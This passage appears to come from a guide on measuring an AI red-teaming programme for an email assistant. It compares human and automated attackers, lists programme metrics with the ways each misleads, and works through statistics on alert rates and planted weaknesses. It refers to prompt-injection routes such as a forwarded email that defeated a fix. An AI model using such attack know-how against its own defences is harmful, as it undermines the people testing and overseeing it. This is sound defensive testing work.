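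The evidence seems to conflict on whether people or software are better at finding attacks. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants. People succeeded in all of a selected group of test cases, and the automated search succeeded in 69%. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red, its automated attacker, succeeded in 84% of the scenarios from a 2025 competition and people in 13%. GPT-Red was newer than the automated search and could practise on the target model. The scenarios were also fixed in advance, and Wallace and colleagues note that people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't consider. For the email assistant, it makes sense to have software reword emails and the red team look for new routes, such as the forwarded email that defeated the first repair of Finding 14.

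### Measures for a company's own programme

These experiments test models and defences, not a programme in which people record findings, meet deadlines and answer alerts, so the provider needs its own measures. The seven below are easy to calculate, but each can improve while the product stays just as vulnerable.

| Measure | Ratio | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques covered | Techniques tested at least once ÷ techniques on the list that apply to the product | One feeble attempt counts as much as a week of work |
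| Tests prevented | Tests that a control stopped ÷ all tests | Easier tests raise it |
| Tests alerted | Tests that succeeded and raised an alert ÷ all tests | It falls when a new control stops attacks that used to raise alerts |
| Average time to detect | Total minutes from attack to alert ÷ attacks that raised an alert | Missed attacks drop out of the average |
| Repeat findings | New findings with the same cause as a closed one ÷ all new findings | It depends on how the company decides that two causes are the same |
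| Findings reopened | Closed findings that later reopened ÷ all closed findings | A company that never retests scores a perfect 0% |
| Ordinary tasks broken | Tasks completed before a fix but not after it ÷ tasks completed before | Some tasks fail at random, even without a fix |

Coverage can change even when the amount of testing stays the same. If the red team has tested 18 of 30 relevant techniques, coverage is 60%. If the public catalogue then adds 15 more that apply, coverage drops to 40%. The provider should report the number of techniques tested, the number that are relevant, the percentage, and how many different attacks the team tried for each technique.

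Average time to detect can rise even when detection improves. Suppose four attacks raise alerts after 5, 10, 15 and 30 minutes, an average of 15. The next quarter, the same four take just as long to detect, and the blue team also detects two difficult attacks that it used to miss, after 120 and 180 minutes. The average rises to 60 minutes. One remedy is to use the median and count every missed attack as slower than all the detected ones. If more than half of the attacks go undetected, the median is "not detected".

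When calculating the reopening rate, the provider should count only findings that closed at least six months ago, because a finding that closed last week has had little chance to reopen. A rise in the rate may be a good sign, since the first automatic tests for old findings will probably reopen some whose fixes had stopped working months earlier without anyone noticing.

A fix can break more ordinary tasks than the drop in the total shows. Suppose the assistant completes 190 of 200 tasks before a fix and 188 after it. The fix may have broken eight tasks while six others started to work. The share of previously completed tasks that now fail is then 8 ÷ 190, or 4.2%. The testers should also run the old version twice to see how much the results vary without the fix. If seven tasks that succeed on the first run fail on the second, the fix may not have broken anything.

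### Is the change larger than chance?

If alerts fire on 6 of 20 tests in one quarter's exercises and 11 of 20 in the next, a manager's slide will show a rise from 30% to 55%, and the blue team will want credit for the increase.

Fisher's exact test starts from the totals, which are 17 alerts in 40 tests. If the two quarters were really equal, the 17 alerts would be spread at random over the 40 tests. The probability that exactly 6 fall in the first quarter is:

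C(17, 6) × C(23, 14) ÷ C(40, 20) ≈ 0.073

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding the probabilities of 5, 4 and fewer gives 0.10, and counting equally uneven splits in the other direction doubles it to 0.20. Two quarters with the same underlying alert rate would differ by at least this much about one time in five. The result could reflect a real improvement, but it is weak evidence for one. With the same percentages in 40 tests a quarter (12 alerts and then 22), the probability would be about 0.04.

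If the teams repeat the same 20 tests, they can learn more by comparing results test by test than by comparing totals. Suppose the six old alerts still fire and five new ones join them. If gains and losses were equally likely, the probability of all five changes going the same way would be 2 × 0.5^5, or about 6%. The total would also rise from 6 to 11 if seven tests gained an alert and two lost one, but the probability of a split at least that uneven would be 18%. The two lost alerts would deserve attention regardless of that probability.

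The logs may still be enough to answer part of the question. If five new alerts came from five rules that the blue team wrote that quarter, and those rules fire every time, the improvement on those tests is real. It is still uncertain whether the rules would catch other attacks.

A provider that tracks many measures will also see some of them change by chance. With seven independent measures and a 5% chance of a false signal in each, the chance of at least one false signal in any given quarter is about 30%. The exercise lead should decide in advance which one or two measures matter most for the quarter. Otherwise, people can pick whichever measure happened to improve.

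### Fixed tests for the trend, fresh attacks for discovery

A fixed set of tests lets the provider compare quarters, because a change in the score can't come from a change in the tests. But engineers learn what is in the set, and after a year the email assistant may pass every test because they have blocked those particular attacks. OpenAI had this problem when its newest model scored above 97% on several of the company's own benchmarks, which left almost no room to measure further progress. The provider can slow this down by hiding part of the set from the engineers and replacing tests that the product always passes. The replaced tests can stay in the automated suite that runs on every change.

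New attacks can reveal weaknesses that nobody has thought of, but their success rate is a poor measure of change over time. If the red team succeeds more often in August than in February, either a weaker product or a better red team could be the cause. The team can separate the two by attacking the February and August versions with the same people, tools and time. Google runs its attacks against past as well as current versions of Gemini, and Wallace and colleagues used GPT-Red to attack a series of OpenAI's models.

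The red team has to develop attacks separately for each version. If it develops them all on the February version and replays them in August, the new version will look safer than it is, as Gemini 2.5 did at 18%. Developing them all on the August version would have the opposite effect. Testers also improve with practice, so half the team should start with each version and then swap. This requires a working copy of the old product, which may be impossible to get if the supplier has withdrawn the old model.

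### Why fewer findings can mean weaker testing

The number of findings can fall because the red team did less testing, even if the product is no safer. Suppose the email assistant's exercises produce 12 findings in February and 5 in August, but the red team spent 40 days on attacks in February and only 10 in August. It then found 0.3 weaknesses a day in February and 0.5 in August. Findings per day is also a crude measure, since the easiest weaknesses usually turn up first, but it at least adjusts for the time spent testing.

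The tester's skill can matter even more than the time spent testing. OpenAI compared human testers with GPT-Red, and a company that saw only the human testers' results would have thought its product much safer than it was.

The provider can check its testers by planting known weaknesses for them to find. Before the independent assessment in November, an engineer switches off five old repairs on the test copy without telling the outside testers. If the testers find only three of the five, they have probably missed some real weaknesses too. If they also report two new weaknesses, that would suggest about three exist (2 ÷ 0.6), assuming that real weaknesses are as easy to find as planted ones. Real ones are probably harder to find, because somebody has already found each of the planted ones, so three is more likely to be too low than too high. If the testers find none of the five, the absence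 of new findings is almost no evidence about the email assistant's safety, and the provider should look for better testers before it cuts the number of exercises.
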